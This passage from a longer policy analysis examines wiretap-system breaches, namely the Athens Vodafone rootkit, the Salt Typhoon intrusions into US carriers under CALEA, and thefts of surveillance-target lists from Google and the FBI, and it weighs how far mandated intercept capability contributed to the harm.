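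Vodafone lost much of the other evidence through routine operations. The exchanges kept their command logs for only five days because Vodafone wanted the disk space for billing records. In July 2005, with the investigation under way, Vodafone upgraded two of the three servers that staff used to reach the exchange management system. The upgrade erased the access logs, and the company had kept no backups, although its own policy required them.

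Vodafone also destroyed an exchange's visitor books once their six-month retention period had passed. The books covered 24 January, the day of the faulty update, and a state report found that the last person to access the exchange before the failure had a visitor's badge. The police could have seized Vodafone's equipment early on, but they apparently feared disrupting the network, so they interviewed employees and relied on what the company gave them.

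### Inquiries and fines

Greek authorities opened five investigations within weeks. In December 2006 ADAE fined Vodafone €76 million for failing to protect its network. It also accused the company of obstructing the inquiry by not disclosing the surveillance system, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' news report *Vodafone fined 76m over Greek wiretap scandal*. The digital rights group EDRi reported that Vodafone called the fine illegal and planned to contest it at the Council of State. Middleton wrote on the trade site Telecoms.com that Vodafone also called the investigation incomplete because ADAE had not taken Ericsson's role into account.

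ADAE fined Ericsson €7.36 million the following September, according to The Register's *Ericsson fined over Olympic phone tap scandal* (2007). A month later, the telecoms regulator fined Vodafone another €19.1 million for breaching privacy rules, according to Belic's *Vodafone Hellas fined over tapping* (2007).

Prevelakis and Spinellis thought the accusations did more harm than good, because the authorities turned two victims into defendants and lost their goodwill, and other carriers learned to keep quiet about break-ins. Their criticism seems fair in Ericsson's case, since its engineers found the software. It is harder to accept in the case of Vodafone, which lost the server logs and visitor books months after it knew a crime had taken place.

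### Who did it

Suspicion fell early on insiders. Few people can write software for AXE switches, but Athens had many of them because a local company, Intracom Telecom, had spent 15 years developing much of that software for Ericsson. One of the four exchanges stood on the campus of Intracom's main facility. According to Kathimerini, ADAE concluded in 2006 that help from inside Vodafone had been "absolutely necessary" at some stages. Prevelakis and Spinellis agreed that an insider would have made the early stages much easier, but they found no conclusive evidence of one and thought the intruders could have worked remotely.

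The strongest evidence against any particular suspect concerns the shadow phones. In 2011 ADAE traced four of them to a shop in Piraeus, the port of Athens, where someone had bought them in June 2004. The shop's manager identified the buyer as the wife of William Basil, whom The Intercept and Kathimerini describe as a CIA officer at the US embassy. Investigators also linked one of these phones to the embassy. The Intercept reports that the phone's SIM card had been in an embassy handset, while Kathimerini reports that an embassy SIM card had been in the phone. Either way, there were calls to the embassy's switchboard, its Marine guard and its FBI office.

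In February 2015 a Greek magistrate issued a warrant for Basil's arrest on espionage charges. Greek Reporter's *Warrant Issued for Former US Embassy Employee on Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (2015) gives a slightly different count of the phones used for the taps, putting it at three of the four Piraeus phones. In October 2016 a prosecutor proposed that Basil stand trial, according to a Kathimerini report relayed in Statewatch's *GREECE*. Basil had left Greece by then. His relatives there say he would never have spied on the country.

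If the shop manager was right, someone close to the embassy bought phones that received the intercepted calls. That would not show who wrote the software or who gave the orders. Papageorgiou (2020) still described the perpetrators as unknown.

The Intercept goes much further and attributes the operation to the US National Security Agency (NSA). Its main source, an unnamed former senior US intelligence official, said the Greek government secretly let the NSA install the taps to protect the Olympics. According to the source, the NSA promised to remove them afterwards but switched them back on to listen to Greek officials, without telling the US ambassador or the CIA's station chief.

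Documents from the NSA contractor Edward Snowden support part of this. They show that the agency's hackers broke into the systems of Greek communications providers as part of preparations for the Games. But the passages The Intercept quotes don't mention the rogue software or its targets.

ADAE's dates fit the story fairly well. The intruders removed some of the software on 28 September 2004, the day the Paralympics ended, and installed new software less than a week later. But the former official said that the Greeks had triangulated the signals and traced them to the embassy, whereas Prevelakis and Spinellis say that investigators missed their chance to triangulate the phones. In 2006 the ministers showed the press that the phones had used four masts in central Athens, an area that includes the embassy and many other buildings.

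The NSA and the CIA declined to comment. A former official in the Karamanlis government told Kathimerini that Greek approval of the first phase "makes sense" but did not confirm it.

If there was such approval, the first phase would already have been capture, with the Greek government taking part, because Greek law did not allow taps of this kind in 2004. The second phase would have been foreign capture by the ally the government had let in. If there was no approval and the intruders worked for a foreign state, the operation was foreign capture from the start.

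### The death of Costas Tsalikidis

Tsalikidis had accepted the Ericsson software on Vodafone's behalf, and he met with Ericsson's representatives every month. About a month before he died, he told his fiancée that leaving the company was "a matter of life and death". A prosecutor found no sign of a crime against him and closed the file in June 2006, but considered the death causally linked to the wiretaps.

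His family obtained new expert reports and persuaded prosecutors to reopen the case in 2012. An exhumation turned up no poison but revealed a broken hyoid, a small neck bone that strangulation can fracture. The laboratory could not tell whether it had broken before or after death. Two of the three coroners who examined the findings concluded that the cause of death remained unclear. In 2014 a prosecutor closed the case again without explaining why.

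The European Court of Human Rights, in *Case of Tsalikidis and Others v. Greece* (2017), ruled that Greece had breached its duty to investigate Tsalikidis's death properly. The judges called the evidence inconclusive, "suicide being only one of the possible explanations". The ruling covers only the 2012–14 inquiry, because the family had complained too late about the first one. The judges did not find that anyone had murdered Tsalikidis, and the family had not accused the Greek state of killing him. Greece had to pay the family €50,000 plus costs, according to Fox Business' *European court rules against Greece over wiretap death*.

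Within two days, an appeals prosecutor in Athens had asked to see the file, according to Statewatch's *EU* (2017). A third inquiry followed, and The Press Project, a Greek news site, ran its report under the headline *Tsalikidis doubtful suicide has been deemed a murder*. Prosecutors conducted that inquiry, so its conclusion is not a court verdict. Nobody has established whether Tsalikidis helped the intruders, discovered them or had nothing to do with them.

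### Would it have happened without the wiretap function?

The intruders got in by some route other than the RES, perhaps with an insider's help, and gained enough control to rewrite the software on the central processor. People who can do that can probably make a switch copy calls even if it has no wiretap function. The intruders might have adapted the conference-call feature that police once used for taps on early digital exchanges. The shadow phones, the hidden password and the altered commands had nothing to do with any wiretap law.

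Eavesdroppers can also listen without going through a carrier's switch. In the Greek surveillance scandal that journalists uncovered in 2022, the tool was spyware, according to Human Rights Watch's *Greek Court Finds Spyware Executives Guilty* (2026).

Still, the RES gave the intruders a tested way to duplicate live calls without either caller noticing. Without it, they would have had to write that code themselves and run it on switches that carried the calls of a large share of the country. One bad update that delayed some text messages was enough to expose the whole operation. More home-made code would have meant more chances of such mistakes, so without the RES the operation would probably have been harder to build and would have failed sooner.

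The wiretap function made the harm easier to cause and probably longer-lasting, but the harm would likely have been possible without it. This estimate cannot be much more precise because the logs that might have shown how the intruders got in no longer exist.

Greece had no working mandate, which further complicates applying the test there. If Ericsson included the RES because other countries required it, then legislators abroad had added a risk to Greek phones that no Greek legislator had voted for. A government that weighs only the risks of an intercept mandate to its own networks will miss the risk to networks in other countries.

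### Mandate or half-installed mandate

In *A Phone Exchange Rootkit*, a blog post from the time, Spinellis wrote that Blaze and another computer scientist, Steven Bellovin, saw the case as evidence that built-in wiretap interfaces invite abuse. Bellovin also stressed the importance of logging and sound procedures, which Spinellis agreed had been badly lacking.

A defender of mandates can answer that Vodafone never had a proper wiretap system. It had the part that copies calls but not the part that keeps records, the interception management system (IMS), and it had no legal duty to look after either. The IMS would have provided a list of authorised taps to check against. Prevelakis and Spinellis give this argument some support, saying that the missing IMS helped the intruders escape detection for so long.

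This defence is weaker than it looks. The audit compares the IMS's list of taps with the switch's official register, and the rogue software kept its numbers out of that register, so an auditor would have found no discrepancy. Koronias told investigators that the rogue software worked "independently of whether the lawful interception system was activated". He had an obvious interest in saying so, but his claim is consistent with the technical evidence. The IMS might still have helped if the intruders had failed to hide from it, but they had hidden from everything else on the switch. Once Greece had genuine police targets, the IMS would also have held a list of them that the intruders could steal.

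Half-installation did matter in another way, because nobody at Vodafone had the job of looking after a feature the company had not bought. A carrier that carries out court orders every week has staff who know the system and would have some reason to check it. The unused function should have been easy to guard, since Vodafone had no lawful taps on these switches and a single active tap would have proved that something was wrong.

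Vodafone could have caught the intruders without the IMS. Whenever a target was on a call, the exchange also connected to one of the same 14 prepaid numbers. Prevelakis and Spinellis point out that a statistical analysis of the call records, of a kind phone companies already ran for marketing, might have revealed this pattern.

So the critics have the stronger argument, although Athens is an unusual case to generalise from. The copying function itself created the risk, and neglect made it worse. Vodafone ordered the rest of the wiretap system in October 2005, and Ericsson delivered it in November. The added components gave the company proper records of lawful taps, but they would not by themselves have stopped someone who could rewrite the switch.

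Ericsson's digital key would not have stopped the intruders either. Such a key keeps customers from using features they have not paid for, and the intruders bypassed it. To protect carriers that had no use for wiretaps, Ericsson would have had to leave the copying code out of their software and maintain a separate version for countries that required it.

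## The Chinese breach of US phone companies found in 2024

The Chinese hackers whom Microsoft named Salt Typhoon broke into US carriers that had complete wiretap systems. CALEA required these systems, and the carriers' staff routinely used them to carry out court orders. The breach is therefore a better test of a working mandate than the Athens case, in which Vodafone Greece had only half of a wiretap system and no legal duty to look after it.

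US officials have confirmed that the hackers reached wiretap systems. They have said much less about how the hackers got in or what they did there, so people still argue about how much of the damage to blame on CALEA.

### From the first investigation to late 2026

The US National Security Agency and the security services of nine other countries traced the hackers' operations back to at least 2021, years before the public heard of them, according to The Washington Times (2025). The agencies listed government, transport, hotel and military networks among the targets, along with telecoms.

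The FBI began investigating the break-ins at US carriers in late spring 2024, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The campaign became public in late September. In October the Wall Street Journal reported that the hackers might have had access for months to the systems carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps.

In November the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, jointly confirmed that hackers affiliated with China had stolen data from several carriers, including some data that courts had ordered the carriers to provide. The Record's *US agencies confirm Beijing-linked telecom breach involving call records of politicians, wiretaps* dates the investigation from late October, but a senior FBI official told reporters on 3 December that it had started months earlier.

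At the end of December, Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser at the White House, announced that a ninth US carrier had been breached (Tucker, 2024, *A massive Chinese campaign just gave Beijing unprecedented access to private texts*). She said voluntary security practices had proved inadequate, and the FCC was due to consider mandatory ones the next month. By August 2026, the known victims also included the satellite company Viasat, the cable company Charter and the broadband provider Windstream (SC Media, 2026, *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers*).

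The US government blames the Chinese state. In January 2025 it sanctioned a person and a cybersecurity company in China for allegedly helping the hackers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025). Orion Policy Institute's *APT Profile* (2026) links the group to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. China denies responsibility, and its officials have called the allegations disinformation, teiss reported.

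### How many companies, countries and people

The published counts rose over two years. Two of the broadest come from FBI official Michael Machtinger, in CyberScoop's *FBI* (2026), and from FDD (2026), a brief by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank.

| Date | Figure | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Early December 2024 | About 80 providers in the US and abroad, and some 150 people whose communications the hackers accessed | Nextgov, drawing on earlier press reports |
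| December 2024 | At least 8 US carriers, and dozens of countries | Biden administration officials, in Tucker |
| 27 December 2024 | 9 US carriers | Anne Neuberger, in Tucker |
| February 2026 | More than 80 countries | Michael Machtinger, in CyberScoop |
| August 2026 | Hundreds of companies | SC Media |
| August 2026 | Information on "nearly every American" | FDD |

These figures measure different things. The 2024 figure of 80 counts providers, the 2026 figure of 80 counts countries, and the "hundreds of companies" may include firms outside telecoms, since the group also attacked hotels and transport. The count of US carriers has barely changed, and Bloomberg still put it at "at least nine" in November 2026.

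The number of people affected is the least certain figure. Officials declined to estimate it at the December 2024 briefing, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024). Neuberger said later that month that the government did not know the precise number, partly because the hackers had been careful. FDD's claim about nearly every American goes well beyond what officials said in 2024, when they believed most of the people whose records the hackers took were in the Washington area. An exact count may never exist, because many of the breached systems did not keep proper logs.

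### How the hackers worked

As late as January 2025 the Congressional Research Service wrote that the hackers' methods were not public. Officials and companies have since described them in outline.

The hackers mostly exploited basic weaknesses, without needing advanced tools. Intelligence agencies sometimes break in through flaws that even the software's maker does not know about, but Machtinger said in February 2026 that "it is not what we saw in Salt Typhoon". CyberScoop's reporting had found plenty of basic weaknesses in US telecoms, where many companies run networks patched together from those of firms they have bought.

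The advice that US and allied agencies gave carriers in December 2024 suggests what the weaknesses were. The agencies had often seen the hackers target features specific to Cisco equipment. They told carriers to set stronger passwords, switch off Telnet (an old program for controlling machines remotely), and manage their equipment over a network isolated from customers' traffic. Without that isolation, someone who takes over a router has a much better chance of reaching everything else the carrier's engineers can reach, including the wiretap system.

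The hackers used more than one method. They entered some carriers through overseas servers. T-Mobile, which has given the most specific public account of a break-in, says they came through another company. According to TeleSemana's *T-Mobile revela cómo contuvo a Salt Typhoon mientras los intentos de intrusión* (2026), they used an outside fixed-line provider's connection and impersonated a trusted router at the edge of T-Mobile's network.

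T-Mobile says it stopped the hackers at its network equipment, before they could reach customers' calls, voicemails or texts. Its security chief, Jeff Simon, and three colleagues ended the break-in by cutting the cable of a compromised system in a data centre in Bellevue, Washington. The company benefits from this account, which TeleSemana notes has too little technical detail for outsiders to check how far the hackers got.

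### What they took

The FBI and CISA said in their joint statement that the breach exposed customers' call records, the private communications of a limited number of people, and "certain information" that was subject to court-ordered requests from US law enforcement.

The call records were by far the largest set of stolen data, but they contained no audio or text. Neuberger said officials believed that the hackers wanted to identify the phones' owners and then spy on those who were "government targets of interest". On that account, the hackers used the bulk records partly to choose whom to listen to.

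The records would be valuable even if the hackers had never listened to any calls. If a phone is in a Virginia suburb at night and at an intelligence agency during the day, its owner probably works at the agency. The owner's calls show who their colleagues are, and a call to a reporter the evening before a leak suggests that the owner was the source. A foreign intelligence service can also return to the records years later, when someone who was of no interest at the time becomes of interest.

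The hackers took the content of calls and texts from a much smaller group. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2024) reports that they retrieved audio of calls, and that many of these victims worked in government or politics. The hackers targeted Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, and JD Vance, according to Defense One's *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (2026). A foreign intelligence service can learn from such calls what politicians intend to do before they announce it, whom they trust, and what they want to keep private.

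The hackers could get from the carriers only what the carriers themselves could read. ASIS reported that federal officials responded to the breach by recommending that Americans use encrypted communications.

The court-ordered material is the hardest loss to assess because the joint statement describes it vaguely. "Information that was subject to U.S. law enforcement requests" could mean the orders themselves, which would reveal who is under surveillance. It could also mean the calls that a wiretap had copied, or ordinary customer records that a court had told the carrier to hand over.

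If China obtained the wiretap orders, Landau thinks the loss was enormous. China could check them for its own agents, and it would also have learned about Russian, Iranian and other agents, so US intelligence would have to assume that those cases were compromised too. She compares the damage to putting Kim Philby, the British intelligence officer who spied for the Soviet Union, in charge of the FBI's Russian counterintelligence. An intelligence service that knows the FBI is listening to a line can also use that line to feed the FBI false information.

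That comparison holds only if the stolen orders included foreign intelligence cases. A list of suspected drug dealers, the usual targets of criminal wiretaps, would be of little use to Beijing. The FBI official said at the December briefing that carriers also use their CALEA systems for foreign intelligence orders, including orders against Americans who act for a foreign power. But the official would not say which foreign intelligence systems the hackers had accessed, and the FBI declined to say whether the hackers had reached classified material.

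### Were the wiretap systems the way in?

In a passage that Landau quotes, the Wall Street Journal reported that the hackers had penetrated the networks of broadband providers, "potentially accessing information from systems the federal government uses" for wiretap requests. In this account, the hackers may have reached the wiretap systems once inside, but many people concluded from the first news reports that they had entered the carriers through those systems.

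Commentators went further. Reason (2024) quoted two EFF staff members, who wrote that the path companies had set up for law enforcement "was apparently compromised and used by China-backed hackers". Readers could easily take this to mean that the hackers first got into the networks through the access built for police.

Landau made the most careful version of the argument on 13 November 2024. She acknowledged that the Journal had not explicitly blamed CALEA, but wrote that the breach "almost certainly occurred as a result of" the law. She based this on how wiretap systems are designed, and suggested that the hackers might have first got in through one of the outside firms that handle wiretaps for smaller carriers.

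She wrote that CALEA "appears" to have made such hacking easier, and pointed out that she chose that word because "no technical details have been forthcoming". She had no forensic evidence from the carriers, so her confidence came from what she knew about the systems in general.

Some evidence came three weeks later, at the December briefing, when the FBI official said that the hackers had accessed the CALEA environment but had not necessarily entered there first in every case. At the two victims investigators had examined in enough detail to tell, the hackers had been elsewhere in the network, "conducting reconnaissance before pivoting to the CALEA system and surrounding devices". The official also said that the campaign's aims were much broader than the wiretap systems.

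This evidence is better than Landau's, but it covers only two companies, when officials knew of at least eight US victims. "Not necessarily" also allows that the wiretap system did come first at other carriers. The FBI is not a neutral source, because it lobbied for CALEA and depends on it, so it would rather the public blamed weak passwords than the law.

Later accounts mostly support the FBI, though. T-Mobile says its intruders came through another provider's connection. Machtinger blames basic weaknesses, and so, more surprisingly, does Li Yan, an analyst at a state-backed think tank in Beijing who was trying to defend Chinese companies. *US Congress ‘Salt Typhoon’ report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence* (Chen, 2026) quotes Li as saying that studies by Cisco's security researchers, Microsoft and a Singaporean regulator showed that the hackers had started with publicly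 known flaws in commercial equipment and stolen staff accounts. The FBI and the think tank have very different motives, but neither describes the wiretap systems as the way in.

So the claim that CALEA let the hackers into the carriers now has little support. But if "the breach" in Landau's sentence means the theft of wiretap information rather than the whole break-in at the carriers, the FBI official's account fits it quite well. The hackers surveyed the network and then moved to the wiretap system, which suggests that they thought it was worth targeting. In 2025, Landau was still citing Salt Typhoon as a prime example of the dangers of mandated access, according to JED (2025), a magazine on electronic warfare.

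Blaze's argument does not depend on how the attackers got in. In testimony to Congress that April, quoted by Schneier, he said that breaking into telecoms infrastructure is now "little different from performing any other kind of computer intrusion". He considered something like Salt Typhoon inevitable.

This argument can be used for or against mandated access. If phone networks are as easy to break into as other computer networks, hackers don't need a wiretap system to get in, and abolishing CALEA would not have kept them out. But a wiretap system inside such a network is only about as safe as the routers around it, and Congress required carriers to build wiretap systems without setting a security standard for the routers.

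An independent inquiry could settle most of this by establishing how many carriers' wiretap systems the hackers reached, whether they reached any of them first, and whether they used any to tap a phone. The Congressional Research Service noted in January 2025 that the press expected the Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigates major hacks, to examine the case, but the timing was unknown.

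### The warning from 2022

CISA commissioned a report on the security of US telecoms, which warned it about the phone network. The report was ready in June 2022, more than two years before the breach became public, but CISA kept it secret for four years. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group in Washington, sued for the report under the Freedom of Information Act and published a redacted version on 19 November 2026.

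The 111-page report deals largely with Signaling System 7 (SS7), a protocol that phone companies around the world use to tell each other how to connect calls and deliver texts, and to find out where a roaming customer is. It warned that US networks had "major structural vulnerabilities" and that foreigners could readily compromise them "from anywhere in the world", according to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal.

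Two former US officials told Bloomberg that the hackers had not used SS7 to gain access to the carriers, though one said they had used it for some of their early reconnaissance. The warning about SS7 therefore concerned a different flaw from those that let the hackers in, and it is not evidence that CISA knew how they would get in and did nothing. The same companies had neglected both the SS7 flaw and the ones the hackers used to get in.

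Kevin Briggs, a former senior CISA official who helped commission the report, told Bloomberg that he had pushed for its release but his superiors had blocked it. He said they feared for the agency's relationship with the telecoms industry because the report criticised the industry's security and recommended more regulation. CISA has said it did not act on the recommendations because the report "makes technical claims without presenting the supporting information" needed to check them. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group, said that the report contained nothing new and that 4G and 5G networks do not use SS7. That answers only part of the criticism, because the report also covers Diameter, the protocol that replaced SS7 for many functions in 4G networks.

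Senator Ron Wyden, whose office CISA had briefed on the findings in 2023, argues that if the agency had published the report in 2022, Congress could have imposed security standards in time to prevent the breach. General standards might well have helped, because rules on passwords and network isolation would have covered the weaknesses the hackers used, but it is doubtful that Congress would have passed them. Nearly two years after the breach became public, Starks (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*, reported that two senior senators, Mark Warner and Ted Cruz, had introduced a bill to set up a group from government and industry that would write voluntary security practices for carriers.

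The 2022 report supports the defenders of mandates in one respect, because no wiretap law created the flaws in SS7. The flaws date from a time when a few phone companies trusted one another, and they let foreign spies track phones and intercept communications in countries with or without a mandate.

### The House report and China's reply

In August 2026 the House Select Committee on the CCP identified Chinese phone companies that still had equipment in the United States as another possible source of help for the hackers. Between 2019 and 2022 the FCC had denied or revoked the licences that three state-owned companies, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, needed to provide certain telecoms services. But it had not made them remove their equipment or disconnect from US networks. According to the committee's *Stranger Pings* (2026), they remained "deeply embedded" in the US internet.

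The committee examined how traffic could reach 58 groups of internet addresses that CISA had linked to Salt Typhoon's servers. It looked at routes between 22 and 25 September 2024, as the campaign was becoming public. China Mobile's international network appeared in them at least 192 times. The committee argued that this helped keep the hackers' servers reachable while US defenders were trying to cut them off.

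The committee did not allege that staff at China Mobile's US subsidiary knew about the hackers, and it acknowledged that the routing data did not definitively link the company to them. Any large international carrier appears in many internet routes, so the 192 appearances would be more informative if compared with a figure for China Mobile's competitors.

The committee also counted nearly 109,000 incidents since 2018 in which networks linked to China or Hong Kong had announced US internet addresses as their own, which can divert American traffic through their equipment. It acknowledged that some of these may have been mistakes.

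China's embassy in Washington accused the US of "overstretching the concept of national security". In the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, Li complained that nobody had shown a causal link between the Chinese carriers and the hackers, and that the committee had offered no routing records or other hard evidence. The committee more or less agrees that no causal link has been shown. But Li was wrong about the evidence. The investigation relied heavily on routing data, and the committee says that Cloudflare, a large US internet company, checked parts of the analysis. Li was commenting on press accounts of the report, which had just come out.

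Chen also quotes Li saying the Chinese companies had not had a full opportunity to respond. The committee had subpoenaed all three after they failed to cooperate voluntarily and interviewed some of their staff under oath.

The House findings show how exposed a phone network is for reasons unrelated to wiretaps, though they have no direct bearing on CALEA. Carriers have to connect to one another to be useful, and hostile governments own some of them.

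### Whether the hackers have gone

Jeff Greene, a senior CISA official, said at a December 2024 briefing that "we cannot say with certainty that the adversary has been evicted", because the government still did not know the full scope of what the hackers were doing.

In the latest official assessment, from February 2026, Machtinger said that the companies that had worked with the FBI and CISA early on had been the most successful at limiting the damage. He also said that the threat from Salt Typhoon and the rest of China's intelligence apparatus was "still very, very much ongoing". He was describing the group's activity around the world, and did not say whether the hackers were still inside any particular US carrier.

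Carriers may find it difficult to prove that the hackers are gone, because they need to know everywhere the hackers went, and the missing logs make that hard. T-Mobile could cut a cable because it had caught the hackers early and knew which machine to disconnect.

### How much of the damage needed CALEA

The counterfactual test gives a different answer for each of the three losses.

Of the three losses, the clearest case is the theft of the call records, which affected the most people and would almost certainly have happened without CALEA. Carriers would keep these records for billing with or without the law. Hackers who want everyone's records can copy the billing databases, so they have no use for a function that retrieves one subscriber's.

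It is harder to judge whether the hackers used a wiretap function to get the calls and texts. Two facts are consistent with this but do not show it. A CALEA system secretly copies a chosen person's calls, which is what the hackers wanted. The known number of victims, about 150, is also close to the 106 people whose phones the Athens intruders tapped with a wiretap function.

The hackers could also have intercepted communications without using the wiretap systems. Texts pass through a carrier's message servers and voicemails sit in storage, so a hacker who controls those machines can read or hear them. Network engineers also copy live traffic to track down faults, and someone who controls the right router can misuse that ability. Following live phone calls this way for months would take more work than typing a number into a wiretap system, and would probably carry more risk of discovery.

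No official has said publicly which method the hackers used. If they used the wiretap systems, CALEA made the spying easier and perhaps let them follow more people for longer; otherwise, it made no difference to this loss. Either way, a state with this much access to the networks could probably have listened to at least some of its targets without CALEA.

The law is not to blame for the calls being readable either, because it allowed carriers to offer encryption that they themselves could not undo. Carriers seldom did, and the people safest from Salt Typhoon were using apps from other companies.

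CALEA probably contributed more to the third loss, the court-ordered material, than to the others. But some of that material would have existed without the law, as it did in the 1980s, when the hacker Kevin Poulsen got into the wiretap databases of Pacific Bell, the California phone company.

But those databases were scattered, so a spy who wanted a national list would have had to break into many of them. Landau argues that CALEA led carriers to store the orders more centrally and to automate the work. If that is right, hackers already inside a large carrier could collect in one place what would once have taken dozens of break-ins. Without the mandate, they might still have stolen some orders, but probably fewer and more slowly.

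This estimate assumes that the hackers took material from the wiretap systems. If the "certain information" in the joint statement was mainly customer records that courts had ordered carriers to hand over, CALEA mattered much less, because carriers must comply with such orders even without a wiretap system.

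## Stolen lists of surveillance targets: Google and the FBI

Salt Typhoon may have taken court orders from US carriers that would have revealed to China whom the FBI was watching. Chinese hackers had apparently looked for the same information at Google about fifteen years earlier. In February 2026 the FBI discovered that intruders had reached such information in one of the bureau's own surveillance systems.

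### The surveillance orders at Google

In 2010, Google announced that hackers in China had attacked it to get information about human rights activists, as Datamation's *China's Aurora attack was really a counterespionage effort* recalls. The hackers had stolen some of Google's intellectual property and gained partial access to some activists' email accounts.

Three years later The Washington Post published a different account, *Chinese hackers who breached Google gained access to sensitive data* (Nakashima, 2013). Current and former US officials told the newspaper that the hackers had also reached a database with years' worth of information about US surveillance targets, including court orders for surveillance of Gmail users. According to The Verge's *Chinese hacker gmail breach exposed thousands of court orders*, many of the orders came from police departments working on routine cases, but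 some were issued under the 1978 foreign intelligence law and could show which Chinese agents the FBI had found. Hot Air's *Officials* (2013) quotes one of the Post's sources as saying that people who know they are under investigation can destroy information.

Both accounts could be true, since hackers who broke into Google could have wanted both the activists' emails and the court orders. But the second account comes from anonymous officials, who were more certain that the hackers had reached the database than they were about the motive. The Post reported only that the breach "appears" to have been aimed at identifying Chinese operatives under surveillance, and that it was unclear how much the hackers had learned.

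### What a spy service learns from a list of numbers

Suppose a foreign intelligence service runs 20 agents in the United States and steals a list of 3,000 phone numbers that the FBI is monitoring. The list contains no names, so most thieves could do little with it, but the service knows its agents' numbers and can search for them in seconds.

Suppose an intelligence service finds three of its agents on a stolen list of FBI surveillance targets. The FBI has evidently noticed them, and the service can act on that. John Fokker, a former Dutch police official who works for the security company Trellix, told Nextgov/FCW that such data gives a service "a heads up of who they need to cut ties with, or bring back" (*Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers*, 2026).

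If the list has dates, they can help the service work out how its agents were discovered. Three agents whom the FBI began monitoring in the same week may have shared a contact, or an informer may have named them all. The service can look for the leak and close it before it loses more agents.

If the service also steals the targets' call data, that data might include a fourth agent's number only because she once phoned one of the three. The FBI has her number but may not have realised who she is, and the service can move her before the FBI finds out.

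The other 16 agents do not appear anywhere. How safe they are depends on how complete the list is. If *p* is the service's estimate, before the theft, of the chance that the FBI was watching any given agent, and *c* is the share of watched people who are on the list, then the chance that the FBI is watching an agent who is not on the list is *p*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *pc*). If *p* is 20 per cent, the results are as follows.

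| Share of watched people on the list | Chance that the FBI is watching an unlisted agent |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 2% |

These inputs are invented, but the pattern holds for others. A match is useful however short the list is. The service learns very little from the absence of a match if the list comes from one local phone exchange, but a great deal if the list covers nearly everyone the FBI is watching. The service could still wrongly conclude that an agent is not being watched, for example if the FBI is following him on foot or tapping a phone the service does not know about.

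The theft is most useful to the thieves while the FBI doesn't know about it. Once the FBI finds out, it can assume its spy cases have been exposed and change its methods, or arrest suspects before they leave the country.

China has apparently made such comparisons with other stolen data. According to Foreign Policy's *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe*, three former US officials said that around 2013 Chinese intelligence began rapidly identifying undercover CIA officers who flew into African and European countries for sensitive work. In some cases, Chinese operatives started following the officers as soon as they cleared passport control.

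### The breach of the FBI's surveillance network

On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating unusual log entries on a network it uses to manage surveillance. Security Boulevard's *FBI is Investigating the ‘Sophisticated’ Hack of Its Surveillance System*, which draws on the Associated Press, identifies the network as the Digital Collection System Network. The FBI told Congress in early March that the affected system was unclassified. The system held pen register and trap-and-trace returns, the call data that carriers send back in response to an order, and personal details of people under investigation.

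Several specialist outlets identify the system more specifically as DCS-3000, also known as Red Hook, the part of the network that processes call data. IBTimes UK's *Chinese Cyberattack on FBI Systems Reveals Sensitive Surveillance Processes in Ongoing Investigations* reports that neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has confirmed this.

By early April the FBI had established that the breach exposed phone numbers, two people familiar with the matter told Nextgov/FCW. The numbers probably belonged to people the FBI was monitoring. A foreign service could run the comparison above even if the system contained no recorded calls.

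The list's value to China would depend on how many of the targets were suspected spies. CNN's first report, *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activities on critical surveillance network* (Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues), said the FBI uses the network for intelligence surveillance warrants as well as wiretaps. But the intruders reached an unclassified system, and the FBI may keep its most sensitive spy cases elsewhere.

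According to the March notice, the intruders used "a commercial Internet Service Provider vendor's infrastructure" to exploit the FBI's network security controls. The vendor could be an internet provider that served the FBI or a company that supplied such a provider. The FBI later said only that the intruders had gained access through a third party.

The notice also called the intruders' techniques sophisticated. A US official gave Politico an account less flattering to the bureau, saying that an adversary of this calibre will exploit "any unpatched vulnerability or any architectural weakness", as quoted in TechRepublic's *FBI Declares Surveillance System Breach a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). Both descriptions could be true, but the FBI has an obvious reason to stress the intruders' skill.

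TechRepublic also cites a Fox News report that the breach was confined to FBI systems in the Virgin Islands. If so, the intruders may have seen only a small part of the FBI's surveillance records, and they would have learned little about which agents were safe.

On 23 March senior Justice Department officials classified the breach as a "major incident" under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), which requires federal agencies and their contractors to protect government computer systems. Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) explains that the term covers breaches likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security or other US interests. It also covers breaches that expose a significant amount of personal information. The FBI system held a lot of personal information, so the breach could have qualified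 for that reason alone, and the classification does not prove that any spy cases were exposed.

The notice to Congress about the March finding did not name a suspect. The Wall Street Journal reported a suspected Chinese link, which Nextgov/FCW could not independently confirm. The official who spoke to Politico said it was "embarrassing" for the bureau that the adversary it is supposed to track had broken into its systems, and the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee also spoke as though China were responsible. Chinese involvement looks likely, but the public evidence is weaker than in the Salt Typhoon case, where US agencies formally blamed hackers affiliated with China.

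Some people blamed the breach on staff cuts. Damon Small, a board member of the security company Xcape, told Security Boulevard that it was a "textbook example" of what happens when an agency loses experienced people. Only days before the US and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February, FBI Director Kash Patel fired almost two dozen employees, many of whom worked on cyber and counterintelligence cases. The FBI had probably noticed the intruders before those firings. Earlier departures might have weakened the bureau's defences, though nobody has shown that they let the intruders in.

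### Later breaches at the FBI

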